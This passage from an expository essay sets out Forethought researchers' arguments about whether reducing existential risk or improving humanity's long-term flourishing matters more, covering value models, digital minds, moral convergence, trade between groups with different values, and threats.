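MacAskill and Trammell lean towards the higher end of this range and, allowing for their uncertainty, settle on a ratio of around 100. MacAskill adds that the expected ratio could exceed a person's median estimate if they give some weight to the extreme cases. That is true, but someone maximising expected value should compare the expected gains instead of averaging the ratios. Suppose the three pairs of values are equally likely and the best feasible future is worth the same in each. The average of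 the three ratios is about 3,400. But guaranteeing survival gains about 0.059 on average and perfecting flourishing gains about 0.736, so on these numbers flourishing is still the larger problem, but by a factor of about 12 rather than 100. Nearly all the expected benefit of guaranteeing survival comes from the case where S is 0.65, which has the lowest ratio.

### If others replace us

MacAskill and Trammell give two further reasons to think that work on survival is worth less than it seems. One is that another species or aliens might take humanity's place. In the model, the chance that another species would do so raises S, because some futures without humans still count as survival. Suppose the whole 20% risk in the main illustration comes from pandemics that kill only humans, and another species has an even chance of replacing us and doing equally well. S is then 0.9, and preventing those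 pandemics gains 0.01 instead of 0.02.

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) makes the stronger claim that preventing human extinction affects who occupies our region of the universe more than whether anyone does. Suppose other species on Earth have a 50% chance of rebuilding civilisation and, if they fail, aliens have a 50% chance of settling the region. The region then has a 25% chance of staying empty. If the replacements would do as well as humans on average, preventing extinction is worth 75% less than it appears, the same figure the essay gives as an example.

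That reduction depends heavily on how good the replacements would be. If they were half as good as humans, it would be 37.5%. If they were more than a third better than humans, preventing human extinction would make the universe worse in expectation. The probabilities are also guesses, since nobody has observed another civilisation. One commenter on MacAskill's announcement estimated that other civilisations would recover at least 84% of the resources we left unused.

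The discount also varies between catastrophes. A disaster that sterilised the Earth would leave only aliens to replace us, and according to the essay, the most likely ways for intelligent life here to end would also seriously threaten the planet's habitability. A misaligned AI that killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a civilisation of its own. The case for preventing a takeover therefore depends on judging that the AI's civilisation would be worse than ours. Forethought thinks most readers will agree, but sees no strong reason why people who feel able to judge this should refuse to judge whether, say, American or Chinese dominance this century would lead to a better long-run future.

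### Which worlds need rescuing

The other reason, which MacAskill credits to Trammell, is that a world close to catastrophe is probably doing badly in other ways too. If we save it, we should expect its future to be worse than that of a world that never needed saving.

They illustrate this with a world that is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world F is 19% and the risk of existential catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run world F is 1% and the risk is 38%. Averaging the two gives an F of 10% and a risk of 20%, as in the main illustration. Now suppose we learn that a catastrophe would have happened if we hadn't prevented it. The probability of being in the badly run world and facing a catastrophe was 0.5 × 0.38, or 0.19. For the well-run world it was 0.5 × 0.02, or 0.01. We should therefore be 95% confident that our world is badly run, and its expected F is

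$$0.95 \times 1\% + 0.05 \times 19\% = 1.9\%$$

Preventing a catastrophe is therefore worth about a fifth of what one would calculate from an F of 10%. Eliminating the 20% risk would gain 0.0038 instead of 0.02.

F is the average value of futures in which humanity survives. Well-run worlds survive more often, so the correct F in this example is about 12%, not 10%. Using the S × F formula to value the elimination of all risk would give 0.2 × 0.12, or 0.024, which is more than six times the true gain. This estimate is too high because the formula applies F to the rescued futures, which are worse on average than those that would have survived anyway.

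If badly run worlds are bad enough, rescuing them does harm. Changing the badly run world's F from 1% to −2% still leaves an average F of 8.5%, but the expected F of a rescued world falls to about −1%. MacAskill and Trammell consider this kind of result plausible on some moral views, because the worlds at greatest risk may also be the ones where threats and extreme suffering are most likely.

How much this argument matters depends on which catastrophes an action prevents and in which world it prevents them. An asteroid is no more likely to hit a badly run world than a well-run one, so deflecting one gives us little reason to expect a worse future. The example also assumes that an intervention works equally well in both worlds, but safety research might be far more likely to succeed where governments and companies act on it. If it were ten times as likely to prevent a catastrophe in the well-run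 world, then after it prevented one we would be only about 66% confident that we were in the badly run world, and expected F would be about 7.2%.

MacAskill and Trammell raise a possible exception. If a given amount of computing power can support much more capable AI than anyone now realises, the risk of takeover is higher, but a surviving civilisation could also create more value with the same computers. They think the argument that worlds at high risk are badly run is stronger, though they call this debatable.

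One of two further objections from commenters on the announcement was that competition between people, companies and countries has been among the most positive forces in history but also drives risk from AI. A world with a single all-powerful authority might be safer but flourish less, so the worlds that need saving from AI could be unusually good ones. MacAskill agreed with much of the history but doubted that the pattern would continue. Free societies have done well partly because they are good at science and economic growth, and he expects this advantage to disappear after AI matches or exceeds human abilities. He said he felt torn between centralised and decentralised futures.

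The other objection was that the risk from AI depends largely on technical facts, such as how hard alignment is, which are weak evidence of how well a surviving society would do. MacAskill answered that a successful rescue shows alignment wasn't impossibly hard. It also shows that the world had left a preventable danger in place until somebody stepped in, and he thinks a world like that is probably in poor shape. This reply is weaker when the danger is new or hard to recognise, because even a well-run world might not have dealt with it yet. MacAskill called the argument "a bit of a throwaway" that could matter a great deal if it is right.

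### The boundary between the two problems

In the two-factor model, a permanent dictatorship or an AI takeover is a failure to survive if the resulting future has less than 0.1% of the best feasible value. Above that threshold, it can be a case of poor flourishing instead.

A tiny difference in value can therefore change the ratio a lot. Take the five illustrative outcomes used earlier, in which extinction has a probability of 5% and misaligned takeover 10%, but suppose that the value of takeover is very close to the threshold of 0.001. If it is just above the threshold, takeover counts as survival, so S is 0.95, F is about 0.45, and fixing flourishing gains about 23 times as much as fixing survival. If it is just below, S is 0.85, F is about 0.51, and the ratio is about 5.5.

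The boundary also depends on ethics. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a society that never leaves the solar system. One ethical view values this society at 0.0001, so being locked into it counts as failing to survive. Two other views value it at 0.8, so on those views being locked into it counts as surviving and doing well. Futures with astronomical amounts of suffering count as survival because their value is far from zero, so preventing them is work on flourishing.

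MacAskill and Trammell considered dividing futures by whether humans remain in control. They rejected this because the line between human and non-human control is very blurry and futures outside human control aren't all worth about zero. They think some people should work to improve such futures. They kept their own division because, under it, the classic takeover, which destroys essentially all value, at least counts as a failure to survive.

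Neither L nor the value of a particular action depends on this classification. Preventing takeover raises expected value by almost the same amount whether takeover falls just above the threshold or just below it.

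## How narrow the range of near-best futures is

MacAskill's low figure for flourishing depends partly on how many kinds of future would be close to the best. If many would, a civilisation that survived might reach one without trying. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that very few would. They compare a near-best future to an island that a ship sets out to find. The island is easier to reach if it is large or if the crew can navigate, but this essay considers only its size. It asks how many of the futures in which humanity survives would be mostly-great if nobody tried harder than people do today to bring about whatever is best. They call a moral view "fussy" if the answer on that view is very few, say under 1%, and "easygoing" if the answer is many. Even if near-best futures are rare, people might still reach one by aiming for it, a possibility Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss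 in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Societies often make moral errors that cost much of their potential value, and most of their members don't notice.
2. Wealth and freedom wouldn't remove all of these errors.
3. One such error can be enough to lose most of the value of an otherwise excellent future.
4. On most plausible moral views, few of the likely futures avoid every such error.

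### Excellent futures with a serious flaw

The evidence for the first premise is historical. Since the invention of agriculture, most people have lived in societies with some combination of slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishment and rigid social rank. Moorhouse and MacAskill attribute these arrangements to prevailing moral beliefs rather than to a shortage of resources, and note that even the victims often didn't see them as wrong. They think we are in a similar position today. Farming makes tens of billions of animals miserable every year, and their suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries.

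People who don't care about animals usually have some other, equally serious complaint about the world. An opponent of abortion sees more than 70 million killings a year, a socialist sees extreme inequality and alienated workers, and many religious believers see most of the world following the wrong faith. These complaints contradict one another, so no society could satisfy every moral view. They also show that a society can seem fine to most of its members while falling far short by the standards of whichever view is right.

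Abundance might not be enough to reach a near-best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a future they call Common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals and digital beings suffer very little. Many people would consider this about as good as a future could get, but Moorhouse and MacAskill list several ways a society this rich and contented could still lose most of the value available to it.

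One example concerns population. Suppose the available resources could support either 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or 100 trillion people with a wellbeing of 1 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is ten times better. A critical-level view counts only each person's wellbeing above some threshold and subtracts any shortfall. With a threshold of 2, the larger population is much worse than having nobody at all. Either choice would be a terrible mistake according to one of these views, even though the people living in the resulting society would have no reason to complain.

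Digital minds, which could vastly outnumber biological ones, raise a similar problem. If people own them the way software is owned today, they may have far worse lives than they could have had, and owning them may be wrong even if they enjoy their work. But if they have full voting rights and multiply quickly, they will soon control how society is run. On a view that gives special importance to human values, this outcome could lose almost everything worthwhile.

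Theories of wellbeing mostly agree in practice today, because money, health and education make people better off under all of them. They would disagree once a civilisation could design new kinds of beings. A universe of "happiness machines", beings that feel bliss but have no autonomy or growth, would be close to ideal if only conscious experience matters, but nearly worthless if knowledge, friendship and achievement matter too.

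Space settlement could make errors permanent, because the first wave of settlers may capture nearly all the resources that anyone will ever reach. If the first to arrive can keep what they find, a few people may end up owning almost everything. Equal shares would avoid this, but could leave vast resources with people who waste them or use them to do harm. Some environmentalists would want to leave most of the universe untouched, which others would see as losing most of its possible value.

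A society could also be too impatient. At a discount rate of 2% a year, wellbeing a thousand years from now counts for about one 400-millionth as much as wellbeing today, so a society that used this rate would use up resources that could have supported far more wellbeing later. The list also includes banning the most valuable goods as unnatural, and filling the universe with copies of one excellent life when variety matters.

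These examples are good evidence for the second premise, since people wouldn't learn which population to choose by getting richer. They are weaker evidence that the errors are likely, because each is an error only if a particular moral view is correct, and the essay gives no probabilities for them.

### Multiplying or averaging

The value lost to a single error depends on how the different aspects of a future combine. Suppose five things matter and each gets a score from 0 to 1. If the value of the future is the average of the scores, then scoring 0.8 on everything gives 0.8, and 0.5 on everything gives 0.5. If value is the product of the scores, the same futures are worth 0.33 and 0.03. A single very low score lowers the product even more. Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example with six scores, five of them between 0.87 and 0.99 and the other 0.03. The average is 0.78, but the product is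 0.021.

Their toy model, also used in the discussion of the ceiling, multiplies five factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A future better than three-quarters of the others is worth only 0.034. If the best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile, only about 0.6% of futures are mostly-great, so the model passes the 1% test for fussiness. If the same factors are averaged instead of multiplied, about 62% of futures are mostly-great.

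Multiplication makes sense when one good is worthless without another. On the total view, value is the number of beings times their average wellbeing, so a galaxy full of machines that feel nothing is worth nothing, however many there are. Moorhouse and MacAskill also give the example of someone with good health, close friends and a comfortable income who suffers from severe depression, and who may be nearer in wellbeing to the median person than to the people with the best lives. They add that personal wealth follows roughly the distribution we would expect if it were the product of many separate advantages. The comparison with wealth doesn't help much, because wealth is a means to other goods and needn't combine in the same way as the goods themselves. Depression is a better example, but it is unusual in spoiling nearly everything else in a life, whereas someone who lacks only an ear for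 music loses very little.

So a mixture of the two rules seems more plausible than either alone. Even where multiplication is right, the result depends heavily on how low each factor can go. If the five factors range from 0.7 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1, their expected product is 0.44 rather than 0.03. Some errors on Moorhouse and MacAskill's list, such as filling the universe with the wrong kind of being, could plausibly bring a factor close to zero. Others, such as tolerating some inequality, might remove only a tenth of the value on many views.

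The factors are also unlikely to be independent, because a society wise enough to treat digital minds well would probably make better decisions about population and space too. If all five scores rose and fell together, the expected product would be about 0.17, more than five times the figure for independent factors, even though each factor's average score would be the same. Moorhouse, who posts as "finm", made the general point in the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025), a summary of the essay. The model also leaves out futures worse than extinction, since the product of numbers between 0 and 1 can't be negative.

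In the same comments, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that extreme fragility would weaken the case for trying to improve the future. If a great many things have to go right, others will still go wrong whichever ones we fix. Raising the value of the future from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻⁹ of the best is a tenfold improvement, but it achieves far less than protecting a world that was on course for the best. MacAskill agreed that this would be true if there were a hundred factors, but thought it might not be if there were five. Work on flourishing could then be worthwhile, especially in a world that had already got all but one of them right.

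### What different views of value imply

The product model assumes a particular way of combining goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill also make a more systematic argument, based on how the value of a future grows with the resources its inhabitants control.

On a linear view, such as total utilitarianism, twice the resources used equally well produce twice the value. Our civilisation could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Common-sense utopia occupies one of roughly 10²² star systems, so it would achieve at most about 10⁻²² of that value. If some arrangement of matter and energy produces the most value per unit of resources, the best future consists of as many copies of it as possible, and even a universe filled with merely pleasant societies might fall far short.

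In *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against taking a value of 10⁻²² to mean that a future is barren. Common-sense utopia would still be vastly better than the world today, and all the joy and freedom in it would be real. The fraction is tiny because it measures that future against how much more there could have been.

Someone with a linear view should consider a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, vastly better than a guarantee of Common-sense utopia. Most people find this hard to accept. MacAskill and Guive Assadi write in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that, on their own common-sense intuitions, no possible future is good enough to justify giving up Common-sense utopia and accepting a 99.9% risk of extinction.

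A natural response is to put an upper bound on value. In the simplest version, we add up everyone's wellbeing, w, and apply a function f that always increases but levels off below some maximum:

$$V = f\left(\sum_i w_i\right)$$

If Common-sense utopia is already near the maximum, many different futures will be nearly as good as the best, and eutopia is easy.

This works only if the sum leaves out most of the universe. The whole universe is probably enormous and may contain vast numbers of alien civilisations. If their wellbeing counts, everything humanity could do changes the total only slightly, and a curve is almost straight over such a short stretch. A person with this view should then act almost as if value were linear. The view also implies that what we should do today depends on how happy ancient or alien societies were, which MacAskill and Assadi call absurd.

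Eutopia is easy to reach, then, only if the bound applies to the difference humanity makes and is low enough for us to get near it. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that views of this kind violate stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of overall goodness and a higher chance of reaching some. Bounded views also differ in how they treat bads, such as suffering. Some apply the bounded function to goods and bads separately and then add the results. Others subtract the bads from the goods first and then apply the function.

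The following table illustrates the difference. It gives Common-sense utopia a value of 0.8 on the bounded views, following one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, and each further star system of the same quality closes 80% of the remaining gap to 1. A star system full of suffering counts as much against a future as a good one counts for it. The last column subtracts bads from goods first, and once the bads outweigh the goods, each extra system of suffering lowers the value by the same amount, without limit.

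| Future | Linear | Bounded, goods and bads separate | Bounded, bads subtracted first | Bounded above but not below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia around one star | 10⁻²² | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Ideal society across the Milky Way | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ideal society everywhere, except for one star system full of suffering | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Half of all star systems good and half full of suffering, with one extra good one | 10⁻²² | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
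| Suffering around every star | −1 | −1 | −1 | −8 × 10²¹ |

If goods and bads are valued separately, one star system of suffering among 10²² cuts the value of the future from 1 to 0.2. It is easy to get enough goods on this view, but a mostly-great future must contain almost no bads, so the range of such futures is narrow again. Subtracting bads from goods first avoids this, but it makes a universe with torment in nearly half of its star systems as good as Common-sense utopia, provided the good systems outnumber the bad by one. Without that extra good system, the universe would be no better than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "scale tipping" and find it strange that so small a change could matter so much.

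They also doubt that badness has a lower bound. If it had one, then in a world already near the worst possible, it would be worth accepting an even chance of adding any amount of suffering in return for an even chance of enough good to cancel the much smaller amount already there. MacAskill and Assadi describe a future they call Common-sense Infernotopia, in which the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who suffer excruciatingly throughout very long lives. We can accept this future or use a powerful technology that will either end civilisation painlessly before the suffering starts or produce an infernotopia with ten times as many victims. If ten times as many victims make it ten times as bad, we should use the technology only when the chance of the larger infernotopia is below 10%. (The paper states the condition in terms of the chance of a painless end, which reverses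 it.) They find this condition at least fairly plausible, although making a wonderful society ten times larger doesn't seem to make it anywhere near ten times better. Since any infernotopia could be made larger, they conclude that badness has no lower bound.

But if value is bounded above and not below, the worst feasible future is something like 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Humanity's survival would then have negative expected value even if the probability that all accessible resources go towards suffering were only around one in 10²². For almost anyone who held this view, the expected fraction of value lost would exceed 100%, and promoting extinction could be among the best things to do. Eutopia may be easy to reach on such a view, but someone who adopted it because they valued Common-sense utopia so highly will probably not welcome these implications.

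### How much better the best uses of resources could be

On a linear view, the value of a large civilisation depends on how much better the best uses of resources are than the uses people are likely to choose. MacAskill and Assadi examine a strong claim about this gap, which they call Extremity of the Best. They use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If classical hedonism is true, for example, valorium might be the kind of computer that generates the most pleasure per joule.

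To make the claim precise, they start with D, the probability distribution over how efficiently future resources will produce value, given today's evidence and assuming no near-term extinction. They then define two parts of it. D° contains only uses at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient use in D. D* contains the uses with positive value, but leaves out any that reach 90% of the efficiency found at the 99.9th percentile of D. Extremity of the Best says that

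$$E[D^*] < \frac{E[D^\circ]}{1000}$$

In other words, the best uses are on average more than a thousand times as valuable as the ordinary good ones.

The claim that near-best futures occupy a narrow range is about the uses of matter that future people are likely to choose, and they will choose them for reasons. It therefore can't be defended by pointing out that nearly all possible arrangements of matter are worthless. Nearly all possible arrangements of matter also fail to be cars, but that doesn't make people unlikely to build cars.

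A heavy-tailed distribution, in which extreme values are fairly common, isn't enough to establish the claim either. Suppose we ignore harmful uses, and the logarithm of efficiency follows a bell curve, cut off at the level that only one use in a million reaches. The best uses are then about 70 times as good as the ordinary ones if the standard deviation is 1, and about 2,000 times as good if it is 2. Whether the claim is true therefore depends on the spread, which nobody knows. There must also be some cut-off, because a given amount of matter and energy can perform only a limited amount of computation.

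The main evidence for extreme differences comes from people's reports of their own experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky said that a person might give up ten years of life for moments like those he had before his epileptic seizures. Moorhouse and MacAskill think both were probably exaggerating. In a preliminary survey, more than half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second, and many gave much higher ratios. These answers fit a heavy-tailed distribution of intensity, but a factor of two is much smaller than a factor of a thousand, and remembered intensity may be a poor guide to value.

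Psychophysics provides some evidence against a narrow range. Under a Weber–Fechner law, the strength of a sensation rises with the logarithm of the stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds the same amount. Our perception of light, sound and weight roughly follows such laws, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings do too. This would make extreme pleasures rare within any one kind of experience, but there could still be large differences between kinds. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, while holding a baby is still vastly better than eating ice cream.

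People's choices between gambles also count against the claim. MacAskill and Assadi ask readers to compare ten guaranteed years, all as good as the best experiences of their lives, with a gamble that gives a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best possible experience and otherwise ten years with no net wellbeing. Anyone who prefers the guarantee implicitly judges that the best possible experience is less than a thousand times better than their own best. A second comparison removes the risk by replacing the gamble with three days of the best possible experience, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. In both cases, MacAskill and Assadi think the ten good years are intuitively better, or at least not clearly worse.

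These intuitions may show only that we can't imagine anything better. Evolution probably gave us deeper lows than highs, because an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing within minutes but can't gain anything comparable in that time, so intense pain was more useful than intense joy. Minds with a different history might not have this limit. All of this evidence also assumes that only experience matters. If appreciating beauty is valuable in itself, it is hard to see how anyone could tell whether the deepest possible appreciation is a thousand times better than enjoying a sunset.

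MacAskill and Assadi therefore recommend agnosticism about Extremity of the Best. In the earlier *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill say that a fat-tailed distribution seems likely, which sounds less cautious, but their conclusion requires only a much weaker claim. On a linear view, mostly-great futures are rare if few likely uses of resources are even half as good as the best. If typical uses were a tenth as good, a civilisation that filled the universe with them would still lose 90% of attainable value.

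### The case for an easy eutopia

The best reason to think that a good future is easy to reach comes from the gambles used to define value. MacAskill and finm consider a choice between a guarantee of Common-sense utopia and a 10% chance of a best-case future, with extinction in a few hundred years otherwise. They admit that their own intuitions strongly favour the guarantee. Anyone who trusts that intuition must give Common-sense utopia a value above 0.1. Anyone who would also prefer the guarantee to a 50% chance of the best case must give it a value above 0.5, which makes it mostly-great by definition. Arguments about the number of galaxies can change this only if they give us reason to reject the intuition.

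Part of the intuition may reflect a reluctance to gamble with other people's lives rather than a judgement about value. Moorhouse and MacAskill also offer a psychological explanation for why eutopia feels close. We tend to believe that the next attainable improvement would make life almost as good as it could be, and once we have it, we raise our expectations. This explanation is plausible but speculative, and it would cast doubt on anyone's confidence about distant futures, including confidence that something vastly better than Common-sense utopia is possible.

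A defender of the intuition still needs a moral theory that fits it. In reply to MacAskill and finm, a commenter, OscarD, suggested multiplying people's average wellbeing by a function of population size that levels off as the population grows. The exception is futures with negative value, where more people would keep making things proportionally worse. Common-sense utopia could then be close to the best, because its inhabitants are already wonderfully happy and adding more of them matters less and less. The proposal also avoids scale tipping. In a universe split evenly between happiness and torment, average wellbeing is about zero, and one extra happy star system, or even a galaxy, barely changes it.

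MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the basic version of this view. He agreed that it solves the problem of scale tipping, but raised three other problems. First, the view must apply only to the difference humanity makes, or it becomes linear in practice. Second, it makes the value of what we do here depend on how things are going elsewhere. Third, it probably makes near-term extinction better than survival in expectation, because terrible futures can be far worse than good ones are good. OscarD agreed that these were important weaknesses and said they were part of why he favours the total view.

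These objections make the theory hard to accept, but they don't show that it is false, and linear views are also hard to accept because of the 0.001% gamble. Somebody who finds that gamble the hardest thing to accept can reasonably keep judging Common-sense utopia to be mostly-great. On that view, humanity could reach a mostly-great future without settling billions of galaxies or discovering valorium, but it would still have to build a society with very little suffering, as the description of Common-sense utopia requires. Somebody who holds this view would also have to decide how much value is lost through errors that the description doesn't rule out, such as owning digital minds that enjoy their work.

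## Moral convergence and trade

Bostrom has suggested that a sufficiently good civilisation would approach the best path over time. If so, our civilisation could reach a near-best future by noticing and correcting its moral errors, even if such futures are very rare. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how likely this is.

Moorhouse and Carlo Leonardo Attubato describe such a process as a basin of attraction in Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026). In the simplest version, entering the basin guarantees a civilisation a mostly-great future and is the only way to reach one. Fairly good methods for testing beliefs might lead into the basin, because people can use them to find the methods' own flaws. Fairly good institutions might also lead there, by building the trust they need to improve. Other combinations of beliefs and values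 make correction harder. Nobody knows how large the basin is, so the idea explains how a flawed civilisation could correct itself but not whether ours will.

Moorhouse and MacAskill see two main ways to reach a near-best future. Most people with power might reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated by it, or a minority might do so and get much of what it wants by trading with everyone else. Either way, these people would need to want whatever is best, not just the causes they already favour. For example, someone with this motive who fights poverty would switch causes if she learned that something else mattered more. If nearly anyone with power would come to think and act this way under good conditions, even a world dictator might produce a near-best future. A surprising number of people who read drafts of the essay believed this.

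### Would people come to agree?

People with very different worldviews already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, and many of their moral disputes are about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia, for instance, only because they expect different consequences. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that this agreement will last, much as theories of wellbeing would stop agreeing in practice once a civilisation could design new kinds of beings. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and more of it could move their views apart, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after 10 metres but far apart after 100 miles.

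The abolition of slavery and the spread of democracy are weaker evidence than they may seem that societies tend towards better values. Our own values came out of that history, so it isn't surprising that we approve of where it led. Much of the progress also depended on mistreated groups who protested, went on strike and persuaded others. Chickens can't do this, and designers could build digital minds that never object to servitude. This second objection is the stronger one because it applies even if every past change was an improvement.

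Superintelligent AI advisers could settle factual disputes and expose bad reasoning. They might also be much better at ethics than we are. Bostrom once compared our most celebrated philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, because he thought humans were barely capable of philosophy. But people would have to want the advice, and politicians today tend to choose advisers who share their outlook. People may also knowingly act against what they would conclude on reflection. For example, someone might buy their partner a birthday present even though they suspect that, after years of ethical reflection, they would think the money should be spent on strangers.

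### With and without moral facts

Moral realism is the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider agreement more likely if realism is correct, because everyone could discover the same moral truth. But they expect that truth to seem strange to most people and often conflict with what they want to do. Some philosophers hold that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. In that case, people may prefer not to find out. Others hold that a person can believe an act is wrong and have no motive to avoid it. In that case, people may accept the truth and ignore it, just as many people think they should give more to charity but don't. This argument relies on a guess about what the moral truth is like. If it were close to common sense, people would have less reason to resist it.

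If there are no such facts, what is good may depend on each person's own preferences, perhaps the ones they would have after ideal reflection. People would then be more willing to act on their moral conclusions but less likely to reach the same ones. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. They might also reflect in different ways, such as by giving different weight to intuition and theoretical simplicity. If near-best futures are a narrow target, small disagreements like these could lose most of the value on either person's view, though rough agreement would be enough on an easygoing view.

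Many people expect humans to agree with one another after reflection, but not with aliens or AIs. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is less plausible if the best futures are a narrow target. Shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same precise future. Anything that could, such as a decisive argument or an experience that is obviously good to whoever has it, should persuade other kinds of minds too.

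Moorhouse and MacAskill think a person could do more good by working on survival or flourishing in a world where values converge than by seeking personal power in a world where nobody's do, because the future is worth much more to begin with if values converge. They give the example of someone who has a billionth of the world's power and increases it a hundredfold over a lifetime. Without convergence, where seeking power might seem like the best strategy, this might raise the value of the future by that person's standards from one part in a hundred million to one part in a million.

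### What very rich people would want

People may not need to become less selfish for moral aims to receive most of the resources. Suppose someone's utility is

$$u = \sqrt{x} + 0.025\,y$$

where x is the money they spend on their own comfort and y is the money they spend on a moral aim. Economists call this utility function quasilinear, because it is linear in one good and not in the other. Each extra dollar of comfort adds less than the one before, while each dollar for the moral aim always adds 0.025. Comfort is the better purchase until x reaches $400, and every later dollar goes to the moral aim. Someone with $1,000 therefore gives it 60% of their money, and someone with $1 million gives it 99.96%. People in a future economy could be millions or billions of times richer than we are.

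The numbers come from Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), but in that essay y is spending on simulations of oneself. The mathematics works equally well with either meaning of y, which is the main weakness of the argument. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that most resources will go to whichever wants are slowest to satiate, but they see no guarantee that these will be moral. People might want to make as many copies of themselves as possible, own more galaxy-sized art installations than their rivals, or spread a mistaken ideology. Those who save for the distant future may end up owning more of it, but they could be saving for any of these aims.

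Billionaires provide some evidence about how great wealth affects giving. They own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that this evidence is weak, and some billionaires may plan to give later. But it fits another possibility that Forethought considers, in which people spend a fixed share of their money on each kind of good, so someone who gives 6% to moral aims would still give 6% after becoming a billion times richer.

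Self-interest could produce a good future without anyone aiming for one, much as it has made the world richer though few people were trying to do that. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that self-interest would be enough for a near-best future. People looking after themselves have little reason to create good lives for others, and may have reason to create digital servants whose lives go poorly.

### How trade could help

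A minority that aimed at the good might get most of what it wanted through trade. Suppose one group owns 90% of every galaxy and wants a Common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, but doesn't care about anywhere else. A second group owns the other 10% and wants to fill every galaxy with as much wellbeing as possible. Without trade, the first group achieves 90% of the value of its best future and the second 10%, if value rises in proportion to the resources each group controls in the places it cares about.

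If the second group trades its part of the Milky Way for the first group's part of all the other galaxies, the first group's value rises from 0.9 to 1. The second group's rises from 0.1 to almost 1, since it lacks only one galaxy in about 20 billion. The result would be the same if the second group had started with only 0.1% of everything, as long as nobody else wanted the distant galaxies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider this kind of trade the most likely route to a mostly-great future if the target is narrow. It could work even if only one person in a million, weighted by power, had accurate moral views and acted on them. Superintelligent AI could make trade easier by finding good deals and making contracts unbreakable. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. Some of these arguments about convergence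 and trade raised his estimate to close to 10%, and further analysis lowered it to 5–10%.

People with modest aims have the most reason for optimism. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse described someone who needs only their own part of the universe to go well and the rest to contain nothing repugnant. This person could coherently expect a great future even if other values shaped almost everything else. He thought such views might be harder to defend than they first appear, but not hopeless.

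### What defeats trade

If the first group also wants every galaxy, for some purpose incompatible with the second group's, the groups have nothing to trade and the values stay at 0.9 and 0.1. People can compete like this even when their values seem similar. Two people who care only about worship, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Sometimes a hybrid can satisfy both groups, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. But Forethought points out that if two groups start with equal shares and linear values, even a perfect hybrid can only double what each gets.

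A future auction for distant galaxies might therefore attract many bidders besides altruists. Moorhouse and MacAskill guess that if 1 person in N has the relevant altruistic preferences, such people will make up about 10 in N of those with roughly linear preferences of any kind. If N is 1,000, they would be about 1% of the bidders for distant galaxies. The timing of a bargain matters too. People might give up distant galaxies for comfort today, but may want the galaxies as well once they have all the comfort they want.

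Large groups could still gain from funding something that everyone values a little. Forethought describes a million people who each own a galaxy and value simulations of themselves a thousand times as much as happy civilisations. Acting alone, each fills their galaxy with simulations of themselves. If they all agree to create happy civilisations instead, each gets a million times as much of something they value a thousandth as much, so everyone is a thousand times better off.

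Each person would rather let the others pay, so Forethought thinks the most reliable solution is a government that can tax people. It also considers evidential cooperation in large worlds, a proposal in which people treat their own choices as evidence of what similar agents elsewhere in the universe or multiverse will choose. Someone who reasons this way can't expect to free-ride, because keeping their own money is evidence that the others will keep theirs. Both approaches require people to share some preferences, and those preferences could be for something worthless.

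### Threats

A threat can leave its target worse off whether or not the target gives in. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals. People with accurate moral views may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carries out a threat.

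Even if only a few threats are carried out, the future could lose much of its value. Suppose 5% of resources go to producing threatened suffering, the rest go to the best possible use, and bads count for ten times as much as goods, the top of MacAskill's estimated range. The future then has 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45 of the best possible future's value, too little to be mostly-great. On the bounded views that value goods and bads separately, even less suffering would be enough to prevent a mostly-great future.

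If a small but meaningful share of resources goes to carrying out threats, Moorhouse and MacAskill expect trade to succeed reliably only on views where value has an upper limit, bads are subtracted from goods before the limit applies, and bads don't count for much more than goods. If nobody carried out threats, they think trade would fail only on linear views. They would therefore make considerable sacrifices to prevent threats, but they aren't sure that groups with different values would agree to a legal system that reliably did so, or that such a system would last.

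### Concentrated power

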